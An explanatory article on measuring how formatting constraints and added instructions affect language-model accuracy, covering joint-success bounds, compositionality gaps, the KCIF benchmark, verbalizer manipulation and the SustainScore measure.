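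In their averages for the open models, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If an answer had to be both right and valid to count, and the two were independent, the score would be about 32% without enforcement and 51% with it. Scored this way, the same outputs would show a gain of 19 points instead of a small loss.

Scoring rules don't explain all the changes in accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues also found an extreme case when they forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, another structured format. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points because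 it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

The most consistent finding is that formats lower accuracy most when they leave the model no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini lost nine points on hard mathematics problems in JSON mode, which could have been chance. Its accuracy fell to 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, a structured message meant for another program, and wrote only the contents of the message with no reasoning beforehand. When an answer produced this way is readable but wrong, the loss of accuracy is real and a better parser can't recover it.

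### What lenient parsing leaves out

The parser therefore mostly determines how much a knowledge score depends on instruction following. With letter probabilities, a model can't lose marks for a badly formatted reply. With a strict pattern, format can matter more than knowledge, as it did for Mistral 7B, which scored only a fifth of what it did with a lenient parser. With a lenient parser, the score depends very little on whether the model used the requested format, though the request may still have affected its reasoning.

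Lenient parsing is better for measuring knowledge, since a stray dollar sign isn't evidence of poor arithmetic. But the online shop that needs prices in JSON doesn't have a second model to extract answers from badly formatted replies. A leniently scored knowledge test would count a right answer as a success even if the shop's software couldn't read it. The more carefully evaluators remove formatting errors from a knowledge score, the less well the score predicts how often the shop will get a usable answer.

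An alternative is to score format and task accuracy on the same output. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, do this with GSM8K-Format. The model must answer a GSM8K problem in JSON, giving a step-by-step solution and a final number. Format accuracy requires the output to be valid JSON of that form with no text around it, and task accuracy requires the final number to be right.

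Kang and Kim built the test to study activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations as it writes. Here, the steering is meant to give the formatting instruction more weight. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. PASTA and SpotLight are earlier steering methods, run with their recommended settings. DIRECTER is Kang and Kim's own method, which weakens the steering whenever steering would produce an implausible next word.

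| Method | Format accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Prompt with solved examples | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| SpotLight | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

SpotLight made the format almost perfect and cut task accuracy by more than half. Since nearly all of its outputs were valid JSON, parsing errors can't explain the drop. A test of format alone would have ranked SpotLight far above the unassisted model. Solved examples improved both scores, so better formatting doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

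Kang and Kim don't report how often an output passed both checks. For the steered models this hardly matters, because almost every output passed the format check. For the prompt alone, multiplying the two scores gives a joint success rate of about 65%, but the true figure would be higher if most of the badly formatted outputs also had wrong answers.

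## How can two good scores hide a joint failure?

Llama 3.1 8B's separate scores for format and accuracy on GSM8K-Format are consistent with any joint success rate from about 62% to 79%, so the estimate of 65% is only one possibility. Before we call a model's result on a composed task surprisingly bad, we need to know what range of joint success rates its separate scores allow.

### Two scores on the same outputs

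Let $p$ be the share of outputs with the right answer and $q$ the share that follow every instruction. If both checks ran on the same outputs, the joint success rate $J$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(p,\; q)$$

The upper limit holds because an output that passes both checks also passes the harder one. Joint success is lowest when no output fails both checks.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, give both rates for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on the 420 problems of their MathIF benchmark. It got 64.29% right and followed every constraint in 50.71%, which is 270 and 213 outputs. Those add up to 483, or 63 more than there are problems, so at least 63 outputs (15%) passed both checks. At most 213 (51%) did. The independence prediction, which assumes that the parts fail independently, is the product of the two rates:

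$$pq = 0.6429 \times 0.5071 \approx 0.326$$

That is about 33%, or 137 outputs. The table shows how the 420 outputs divide in each case.

| Answer and constraints | Lowest joint success | Independence | Highest joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | 63 | 137 | 213 |
| Right, not followed | 207 | 133 | 57 |
| Wrong, followed | 150 | 76 | 0 |
| Wrong, not followed | 0 | 74 | 150 |

Every column gives the same two published scores, but a user who needs a correct answer in the required form would get one about one time in seven in the first column and one time in two in the last.

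The distance between the limits equals the smallest of $p$, $1-p$, $q$ and $1-q$, so it shrinks when either score is close to 0 or 100%. *IBBench-Light* (2026), a benchmark that tests two different uses of the same record, applies these limits to its own paired score and reports that rates of 95% and 40% put joint success between 35% and 40%. If both scores are 90%, joint success is at least 80%. Two middling scores on the same outputs can therefore hide many more joint failures than two very high scores can.

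### Two scores on different prompts

That guarantee fails when the scores come from different prompts, as they do with MMLU-Pro and IFBench. A model could answer plain questions well but, whenever a prompt contains a constraint, ignore the question and write some text that satisfies the constraint. It could score 90% on both benchmarks and fail every composed task, because IFBench doesn't check whether the answer is right.

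Real models are unlikely to be that extreme, but adding constraints does change $p$. Without them, Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the same MathIF problems. Combining that figure with the 50.71% compliance rate would give a minimum joint success rate of 22%, when the true rate could be as low as 15%. The independence prediction of 36% would also be too high. The compliance rate $q$ can also change with the task, since a word limit that is easy to keep in a birthday message may be hard to keep in a long derivation.

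### When does multiplying work?

The independence prediction is natural for unrelated questions, and *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats it as a basic principle. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that it assumes that each part has the same success rate in the combined prompt as it has alone, and that success on one part is unrelated to success on the other within the same output. They pair mathematics problems from different subjects to reduce the overlap, but warn that this doesn't make either assumption true. For example, a formatting error could spoil both answers, and a model may do worse on whichever problem comes later.

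Differences in difficulty can also make the product too low. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, the model answers correctly 90% of the time and follows the instruction 90% of the time. On the hard ones, both rates are 30%. Assume the two are independent on each prompt. Overall, $p$ and $q$ are both 60%, so their product is 36%, but the actual joint success rate is the average of 81% and 9%, which is 45%. Interference could lower that rate to 36%, and an evaluator who compared it with the product would miss the problem.

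*SciMIF* (2026), a test of instruction following on scientific questions, looked for such a link between correct answers and followed instructions. Five of its six models showed a weak but statistically significant positive association. The usual measure is the coefficient φ, which is 0 when two outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For Qwen3-14B's rates, a φ of 0.1 would raise the expected joint success rate only from 32.6% to 35.0%. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives a reasonable first guess at a single model's joint success rate, but a shortfall of two or three points from that guess means little.

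Multiplying the separate success rates gives a much worse estimate of the joint rate when an evaluator averages over several models first. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to a dozen constraints at a time. With eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. The paper explains the second figure as the product of the individual rates, but 0.407 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The mismatch probably arises because the average combines strong and weak models. A model that meets each constraint 70% of the time would meet all eight in nearly 6% of its responses, while one at 40% would almost never do so. We should calculate the product for each model separately, and preferably for each kind of prompt, before averaging.

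Success on one part of a task can also make the other parts easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models have to make the right cuts by following a manual. They succeeded in 79% of games that required one cut. If each cut were independent, they would succeed in 31% of games that required five, but they succeeded in 52%, apparently because a team that had worked out how to communicate for the first cut could do the same for the rest. Each model played only nine games of each type, so these figures are rough.

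### Three sources of joint failure

The product of the separate scores accounts for error accumulation, the fall in joint success that comes only from having more parts that can fail. This fall can be large. *SWE-IF* (2025), which adds instructions to programming tasks, found that even the best models followed a single instruction less than 90% of the time, and that most advanced models followed every instruction less than half the time when given three or more. Through accumulation alone, a model that follows one instruction 79% of the time would follow all three 49% of the time. A model that starts at 89% should still manage 70%, so if it also fell below half, accumulation could not explain the whole drop.

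Interference occurs when adding one part of a task makes a model less likely to succeed at another. In the experiment with 15 models, the average success rate on each constraint fell from about 72% with one constraint to 40.7% with eight. Accumulation alone would not have changed that rate, since it affects only the chance of meeting all the constraints together.

Some pairs of instructions interfere much more than others. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 possible pairs of 22 instructions. Fifteen were logically impossible to satisfy, such as valid JSON with Markdown headings. Of the others, about 12% failed far more often than the separate success rates predicted. That figure is probably only a rough estimate, because it falls outside the confidence interval printed beside it (4.6% to 11.6%). Most of the pairs that could be satisfied evidently caused no great trouble.

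Testing pairs can still miss failures that appear only when three parts are combined. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence, where any two are easier to satisfy than all three. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) measured how combining types of reasoning affects performance. Arithmetic combined with two other operations was often about as hard as the two pairwise effects would suggest. But performance was 37 points worse than the pairwise effects would suggest on tasks that combined comparing or ranking with both counting and setting up an equation.

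A model may also solve the first part and fail to carry the result into the next step. On the thyroid question, it might correctly settle on option C and then print the text of option B in capitals. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, studied this kind of failure with 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems, in which the answer to one problem becomes a number in the other. In one pair, the model first works out how many of the world's 27 unicorns are female and Scottish, if a third are Scottish and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

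Most models did worse on these pairs than the product of their scores on the separate problems. Hosseini and colleagues ran two checks to find out why. Several models showed interference, solving the first problem less often when a second one followed it, even though the first doesn't depend on the second. Accuracy on the second problem fell only a little when it followed an unrelated one. It fell further when the second problem needed the first one's answer, even when the model had got that answer right. Having two problems in the prompt can't explain this further drop, so the models seem to have trouble using the intermediate result.

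### The compositionality gap

Research on such failures often uses the term "compositionality gap", from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023). Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts that required two steps of recall, and looked for cases where the model answered both steps correctly but got the combined question wrong. For example, a model may know that Jane Austen wrote *Emma* and that she was born in 1775, yet give the wrong year when asked "When was the author of *Emma* born?" The gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models got larger.

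Later papers define the gap in different ways, and the choice of definition can change the result a lot. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures the share of all questions on which a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. Hosseini and colleagues subtract the product of the separate success rates from the success rate on the combined task. A simpler measure, the composition gap, is the rate at which a model solves all the parts separately minus its success rate on the combined task.

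Suppose a model attempts 100 two-step questions. When the steps are asked separately, it gets the first step right on 75 questions, the second on 70, and both on 60. When the steps are combined, it answers 45 questions correctly. Forty of these are among the 60 where it got both steps right, and it gets the other five by luck or some shortcut.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right but combination wrong, as a share of all questions | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
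| The same failures, as a share of questions with both steps right | 20 ÷ 60 | 33% |
| Composition gap | 60% − 45% | 15 points |
| Combined rate minus product of separate rates | 45% − (75% × 70%) | −7.5 points |

Only the last measure makes the usual correction for error accumulation. The others count failures question by question or compare overall rates, and they treat any step the model happened to get right once as one it can do.

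In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MMLU-Pro, use a much stricter version. They break hard mathematics problems into intermediate steps and test each step alone. They count a composition failure only if the model solves every tested step but still fails the full problem, even when given a list of the steps and all their answers. Across six models, this happened on 33% to 48% of 354 problems. Another language model reviewed these failures and attributed 22% to 29% of them to grading errors, such as a correct answer that the checking program couldn't read.

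The researchers also couldn't test the final step separately without giving the solution away, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some models may therefore have failed because that step alone was too hard for them. One case is hard to explain by bad grading or an impossible final step. Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

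### Why repeated attempts mislead

Wang and colleagues count a step as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Many evaluators use such a rule to measure what a model can do at its best, but it makes separate parts look easier than the whole. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two independent subproblems, each of which a model solves half the time.

With two attempts at the first subproblem, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The same is true of the second, so the chance of solving both in separate tests is

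$$0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$$

If the model must solve both in the same run, each run succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^2 = 0.4375$$

The difference, 0.125, is the chance that one run solves only the first subproblem and the other run solves only the second. The separate tests count this as success on both parts, although neither run solves both. With one attempt, both methods give 0.25, so the apparent failure to combine the parts comes entirely from the way we counted.

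The effect grows when the parts are harder. If a model solves each of two parts 20% of the time and has eight attempts, it has a 69% chance of solving both in separate tests but only a 28% chance of solving both in the same attempt. An evaluator could easily mistake this 41-point gap for interference. The effect can't explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found when they supplied the intermediate answers, because the model didn't have to solve those steps again. It could explain much of a gap in a study that didn't supply them.

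The number of attempts can also change which model looks better. In Liu and colleagues' tests on pairs of competition problems, Qwen3-4B solved both problems in a single run 4.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for an 8B DeepSeek model. When one success in 128 runs was enough, Qwen3-4B scored 38.0% and the DeepSeek model scored 37.2%. Some sampling settings also differed between the single-run and many-run tests, so the extra attempts may not account for the whole change. The single-run scores are more relevant to a shop that sends each request to a model once.

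### What a sound study needs to control

An evaluator can attribute a low joint score to interference only by testing the same questions under several conditions, with the same number of attempts in each. The table shows these conditions for the thyroid question.

| Condition | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Base task alone | The question as it stands | The model doesn't know the answer |
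| Instruction alone, on a supplied answer | "Print this in capitals: branch of the thyrocervical trunk" | The model can't carry out the instruction |
| Both together | The question, with an instruction to print the chosen option in capitals | The two scores describe different outputs |
| Distractor instruction | The question, plus "If the answer is a number, write it in words" | Only the work of applying an instruction lowers accuracy |
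| Rerun, or paraphrase of equal length | The same question again, or reworded to match the longer prompt | Chance, or the length and wording of the prompt, caused the drop |

Multiplying the success rates from the first two conditions gives the joint success rate expected if the two parts are independent. The evaluator compares this prediction with the actual joint success rate when both parts appear together, and scores those outputs separately for content and form. If correct answers are less common than in the paraphrased questions, the instruction has interfered with the base task. If the model's reasoning reaches option C but its output gives the text of option B, the model has failed to transfer the answer from its reasoning to its output.

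A distractor instruction does not apply to the case and should leave the answer unchanged. None of the thyroid options is a number, so the model has nothing to convert into words. If accuracy drops anyway, extra formatting work can't be the reason. The instruction may have distracted the model, or the model may have wrongly tried to apply it.

Reruns matter because most models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If we keep only the questions it got right and ask them again, it will miss about a fifth of them even with the same prompt. An evaluator who added an instruction to the second run might blame the instruction for all of these errors.

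The same thing happens in reverse when researchers select failures. Wang and colleagues picked 35 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in four attempts. When they ran the unchanged problems eight more times, the model solved 16 of them at least once. Without that rerun, they might have credited those successes to the hints they were testing.

Their main experiment shows why the added text also needs a control. One of their models solved 96 of the 354 problems without help and 123 when given a list of the right intermediate steps. It solved only 78 when the list came from a different problem, so the gain came from the list's useful content, not just the extra text. A study of formatting instructions needs the same kind of comparison to show that a drop in score comes from what the instruction requires.

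Limits on output length can cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues allowed about 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) for a run that had to solve both problems, but the same number for each problem when the model solved them in separate stages. A model that runs out of tokens before its second answer will fail the combined task even if it could have solved both problems. The simplest remedy is to allow as many tokens for the combined task as for the separate stages in total.

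## What happens when a simple instruction is added to a multiple-choice question?

GPT-4o got 81% of the questions in the Knowledge-Conditioned Instruction Following (KCIF) benchmark right when it only had to print the letter of an option. Its average score fell to 52% when it also had to do something simple with the answer or the options, such as print the answer in capitals. Murthy and colleagues at IBM first posted the benchmark in October 2024 and published it in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources.

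The drop alone doesn't show whether the instructions interfered with the model's knowledge, because the researchers didn't test how well GPT-4o follows the same instructions when it already has the answer.

### The questions and the instructions

The questions come from MMLU-Pro and four other benchmarks. MathQA has mathematical word problems with five options. BoolQ has passages, each with a true-or-false question about it. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing a practical task makes sense. Winogrande has sentences with a blank, which the model fills with one of two words.

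Murthy and colleagues took 150 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and up to 1,500 from each of the other benchmarks. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, which they call frontier models, on a smaller Lite version with about 950 items for most instructions.

Two baseline prompts ask for the right option's letter or its text. The other 13 instructions fall into five groups:

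| Group | What the model must do | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | Print the answer in capitals, in alternating case, backwards, or backwards in alternating case | Yes |
| Formatting | Print a numeric answer to two decimal places or in words, or add a fixed string after the answer | Yes |
| Numbers | Add one to a numeric answer | Yes |
| Wrong options | Sort the wrong options, add one to any that are numbers, or join their last characters | Yes |
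| All options | Join the last characters of all the options, with or without sorting them first | No |

One of the string prompts uses a Winogrande sentence in which the doors at a friend's work are worse than the desks at the writer's work, "because the _ material is stronger". The options for the blank are A, "doors", and B, "desks". The model must print the text of the correct option, without its letter, in alternating case starting with a capital. The expected output is "DeSkS".

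One formatting prompt uses a MathQA problem about a man who walks at 5 km/h and crosses a bridge in 15 minutes. The model must choose the bridge's length in metres and, if the answer is a plain number, print it to two decimal places. The correct option is 1250, so the model should print "1250.00".

Every prompt tells the model to think step by step and to end with the word "Response:" followed by its final output. This setup, with no solved examples in the prompt, is called zero-shot chain of thought.

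To check that the instructions were clear, two computer science researchers worked through 75 items covering all the instruction types and datasets. One gave the expected output on 74 items (98.67%) and the other on 71 (94.67%). They could presumably see the right answers, since few people could do that well on MMLU-Pro's law and chemistry questions. If so, the check measured how well people apply the instructions to an answer they are given, which KCIF doesn't measure for models.

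### Scoring and sorting the errors

Murthy and colleagues score KCIF mainly by exact match, so "desks" and "B" both fail when the expected output is "DeSkS". A looser rule ignores spaces and allows up to two single-character edits, such as a missing comma. That rule would not work for the add-one instruction, because 1250 is one edit away from 1251 and a model that ignored the instruction would pass.

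A program then compares failed outputs in the first three groups with lists of likely mistakes. Knowledge errors are outputs based on a wrong option. Instruction errors include printing a letter instead of text and leaving the text unchanged. An output can be both, as the Winogrande example shows:

| Output | Knowledge error | Instruction error |
|---|---|---|
| DoOrS | Yes | No |
| desks | No | Yes |
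| dEsKs | No | Yes |
| doors | Yes | Yes |

An output that matches neither list stays unclassified. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave such outputs on nearly 48% of the string items. Murthy and colleagues treat them as signs of severe failure. That may be right for so small a model, but a long sentence with one wrong capital letter would probably be unclassified too. The frontier models made fewer knowledge errors than the others but still made many instruction errors.

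### How far the scores fell

The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the expected output, calculated from the drops that Murthy and colleagues report. The last column is the average drop they report across the five instruction groups, as a percentage of the letter score.

| Model | Letter | Text | Strings | Formatting | Numbers | Wrong options | All options | Relative fall |
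|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 77 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 53 | 63 | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83 | 76 | 44 | 42 | 42 | 44 | 38 | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81 | 77 | 31 | 50 | 56 | 54 | 63 | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79 | 73 | 37 | 38 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 60 | 35 | 39 | 38 | 43 | 44 | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75 | 55 | 15 | 18 | 54 | 45 | 46 | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 50 | 12 | 22 | 28 | 17 | 14 | 67.7% |
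| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 90.5% |

In their 2026 abstract, Murthy and colleagues report a 40–50% drop for large and frontier models. This figure is relative to the original score, not a drop in percentage points. GPT-4o fell 29 points, from 81% to 52%, which is a relative drop of 36%. The reported range is slightly too narrow, since the relative drops for the six largest models run from 36.2% to 52.5%.

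The paper prints an average drop of 34 points for Llama 3.1 405B, but the model's drops in the five groups, listed in the same row, average 41 points, or 49% of its letter score. The 34-point figure fits the leaderboard on the project's page, IBM's *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*, which gives the model a score of 48.9% for what appears to be the average over the groups. The two sources agree for GPT-4o. Either Llama's drops by group or its leaderboard score must be wrong.

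Models with the same knowledge score can differ widely on the composed tasks. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 81% with letters, but GPT-4o was 18 points ahead on strings and 7 points behind on numbers. Llama 3.1 405B had the best letter score but trailed both in most groups. Within a family, larger models usually lost fewer points than smaller ones, even when their letter scores were close. Qwen2.5 14B was only 6 points behind the 72B version with letters but 32 points behind on formatting.

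Models scored lower even when they only had to print the option's text instead of its letter. Murthy and colleagues report an average drop of about 20%, but their figures for individual models give an average of about 8 points, or 15% in relative terms. Some models kept printing letters, and some wrote out their reasoning but never gave a final answer. Others copied the text with a small change, such as a missing comma or a corrected typo, which the strict rule counts as a failure. Qwen2.5 7B seems to have gained 11 points from the switch to text, but the reported figure may be missing a minus sign.

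### Are the instructions hard on their own?

If knowing the answer (probability $p$) and carrying out the instruction (probability $q$) are independent, the relative fall has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{p - pq}{p} = 1 - q$$

We would then expect a relative fall of 40% from a model that carries out the instruction 60% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49% on strings, and 49/81 is about 60%. If it could change the case of a given phrase or reverse it only 60% of the time, error accumulation would explain the whole drop.

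That is plausible for a 2024 model. Tokens are often whole words, so a model doesn't receive their letters separately. Six of the 13 instructions involve picking out, reordering or alternating individual characters. People find this tedious but easy, while a model may have to recall how each word is spelled.

Exact-match scoring makes the task harder still when the answer is long. In one PIQA prompt, the model must reverse a sentence about putting jelly on bread and print it in alternating case. The expected output has 69 characters, so a model that got each character right 99% of the time, independently, would get the whole string right only about half the time.

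Some expected outputs are also open to dispute. In the jelly example, the alternation counts spaces as characters, which the prompt doesn't mention, so a model that alternated only the letters would fail. Another prompt has the model sort the options 124%, 120%, 96%, 90% and 64% "in alphabetical order" and join their last digits. Alphabetical order would give 04406, because 120% and 124% would come first, but the expected output is 40604, which comes from sorting by size. The two human checkers sometimes went wrong on decimals too, rounding a number when the expected output cut it off after two places. The sample prompt requires two decimal places but doesn't specify whether to round or cut off.

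An instruction-only control would show how much these difficulties matter. KCIF has none for the string instructions, since all its string prompts make the model answer the question first. The closest substitute is the group of instructions that use all the options, because the model can join the options' last characters without knowing which option is right. GPT-4o succeeded on only 63% of these items, even though they required no knowledge, so a 60% success rate on strings is quite believable. The average drop also includes this group, although it does not really combine knowledge and instruction following.

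We can use the same group for a rough test of whether handling a list of options and knowing the answer are independent. If GPT-4o can do the first 63% of the time and the second 81% of the time, and the two are independent, it should succeed on 51% of the items about wrong options (0.63 × 0.81). It succeeded on 53%.

| Model | All options | Letter | Predicted for wrong options | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
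| GPT-4o | 63 | 81 | 51 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63 | 81 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44 | 74 | 33 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 83 | 32 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36 | 79 | 28 | 38 |

All five models did better than predicted, so there is no sign of interference here. But nearly half of the Lite items for most instructions come from BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, whose questions have only two options. That leaves one wrong option and nothing to sort, and including these easier items could well mask real interference.

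The results for numbers are harder to explain through independence. GPT-4o would have to succeed only 60% of the time when adding one to a number, which seems far too low. This is partly because the baseline, the 81% letter score, covers all five benchmarks, while only MathQA and MMLU-Pro have the numeric answers this instruction needs. GPT-4o's 2024 score on MMLU-Pro was only 72.6%. If the right baseline is about 70%, the implied success rate rises to 49/70, or 70%.

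That is still surprisingly low for adding one. The implied rate for the formatting group is even lower, at 54%, though this group includes long answers that the model must copy exactly. Strict scoring could account for some of the failures, for example if a model writes 1,251 where the program expects 1251. Interference could account for others. An evaluator could easily separate the two causes by giving GPT-4o the correct number and asking it only to add one.

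### Renaming the answers

An older method avoids hard instructions altogether. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, used nine benchmarks in which the model sorts texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A verbalizer is the rule that says which word to print for each class. Li and colleagues tried 12 such rules on 100 examples from each benchmark. They divided the rules into three kinds:

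- Natural rules use a word that fits the class, such as "positive", "1" or "yes" for a positive review.
- Neutral rules use an unrelated word, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative.
- Unnatural rules swap the natural words, so that the model must print "negative", "0" or "no" for a positive review.

Under every rule, the model has to classify the text and then print one of two short words, so the number of steps and the difficulty of printing the output hardly change. GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones. Adding an arbitrary but easy instruction therefore barely reduced GPT-4's performance, which supports the view that much of the loss on KCIF comes from what its instructions require.

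But GPT-4 did worse when the words were swapped, averaging 15.7 points lower under these unnatural rules than under the natural ones. When the swapped words were the class names themselves, it did about as well as random guessing.

Swapping the answer words lowered GPT-4's score by only five points on a set of film reviews, but by 99 points on SICK, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On SICK, GPT-4 must have been right almost every time with the usual words and wrong almost every time with the swapped ones. Guessing between two words gives about 50%, so a score near zero means that GPT-4 could tell the classes apart but consistently printed the wrong word.

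Li and colleagues suggest that the sentence tasks suffered more because they require more reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped a lot on those tasks, but across all nine benchmarks GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with the natural words and without the added line.

This is good evidence of interference, since the same model could classify the sentences and could print an arbitrary word on request. But the instruction here contradicts the word that the model would normally use. Printing "desks" in capitals involves no such contradiction, so we can't assume that KCIF's instructions cause the same interference.

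Evaluators have since used the method on models that also take images. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the original 12 rules to nine text benchmarks. *ChEF* (2023) reduces the effect of knowledge by scoring only whether the model renames its own answer as instructed. If a model answers B and a second prompt renames the options "first", "second", "third" and "fourth", then "second" counts as a success even if B was wrong. KCIF could have used a similar score to estimate how often each model carries out an instruction, whether or not it knows the answer.

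### Instructions that don't apply

KCIF's distractor instructions are better evidence of interference than its main results, because these instructions don't require the model to change its answer. One PIQA question asks how to winterise windows, and the right option is to put weather stripping around them. The prompt also tells the model to increase the answer by one if it is a number. The answer is a phrase, so the model should print it unchanged.

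Murthy and colleagues compared accuracy on such prompts with accuracy when the model only had to print the text of the right option. Excluding instructions to reverse text or change its case, accuracy fell by 5–10% for the Llama models and 20–30% for the Qwen and Phi models. It fell by 10–15% for the frontier models, which surprised the researchers.

The drops were much larger for distractors that involve reversing text and changing its case, at 55–75% for most models and 35% for the frontier models. But many of these instructions partly apply, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. If the answer is 1250 and the instruction is to reverse it and print it in alternating case, the model must still print 0521, even though digits have no case. These drops include failures to carry out an instruction, so they shouldn't count as evidence of distraction.

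The smaller drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The Lite version has about 950 items for each distractor that doesn't involve reversal, and with that many items, two scores would rarely differ by more than four points through random variation. The researchers also didn't select questions because the models had previously answered them correctly, a choice that would have made some decline inevitable.

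The reason the models lost accuracy is less clear. The distractor prompts are longer than the plain ones and phrase the request differently, and KCIF has no paraphrased prompts of equal length to rule out an effect of wording. Some models may also have misjudged whether the instruction applied. The add-one instruction covers percentages and dollar amounts but not numbers with other units, such as the "81.6 cm" in one MathQA problem. The instruction to write numbers in words excludes percentages and currency as well. A model that prints "82.6 cm" has solved the problem but misread the condition, which is a different failure from picking the wrong option.

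The published drops combine these two errors. Reporting them separately for BoolQ and Winogrande would help, because their answers are always words, so it should be clear that the model doesn't need to add 1.

### Would newer models do better?

All 19 models in the paper date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. IBM's leaderboard listed no newer models as of March 2026. KCIF's results may therefore greatly overstate how often current models fail on the same prompts.

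Anyone who adds a newer model to the comparison will need to rerun an old one alongside it. One version of the paper gives Qwen2.5 72B an overall score of 45.1% on the full benchmark, while IBM lists 51.2%. The model's weights are fixed, so the six-point difference probably comes from changes to the prompts, the items or the scoring.

The length limit would also have to change. Murthy and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 tokens per response, which could already have cut off some of the older models when they had to work through a hard MMLU-Pro question and then spell the answer backwards. Reasoning models often write several times that much, so many of their failures under the original limit would come from running out of tokens.

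## Does a constraint the model already meets still lower its accuracy?

KCIF's results left it unclear whether the instructions interfered with the models' knowledge or were just hard to carry out. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by adding only constraints that the model has already met without being told to. Suppose its correct solution to a problem has 20 sentences and doesn't contain the word "metal". Telling it to write at least 18 sentences and avoid that word should make no difference, since it could pass by repeating its first solution word for word.

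*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure based on this idea, called SustainScore. When prompts included constraints the models already met, all 21 models tested failed some problems they had previously solved. But the paper's control experiment suggests that, in mathematics, about half of the average loss comes from simply rewording the prompt.

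### How SustainScore works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem without constraints, and the researchers keep only the problems it solves.
2. They extract constraints from each correct solution, one for each of five types: length, keywords, method, style and structure.
3. They add these constraints to the original problem in random order.
4. The model tries again, and its score is the percentage of these problems that it still solves.

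Short programs extract the length and keyword constraints. GPT-5 drafted the programs and the researchers checked them. For the other three types, a language model (Qwen3-32B) reads the solution and describes its method, style and structure in a sentence each. In symbols, the score of a model $M$ is

$$\text{SustainScore}_M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}},\; C \sim \text{Gen}(M(x))}\big[\, J_x\big(M(x \oplus C)\big) \,\big]$$

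Here $\mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}}$ is the set of problems the model solved at first, $C$ is the set of constraints extracted from its solution $M(x)$, and $x \oplus C$ is the problem with those constraints added. $J_x$ is 1 if the new output solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems at first and still solves 72 of those 80 after the constraints are added, its score is 90%.

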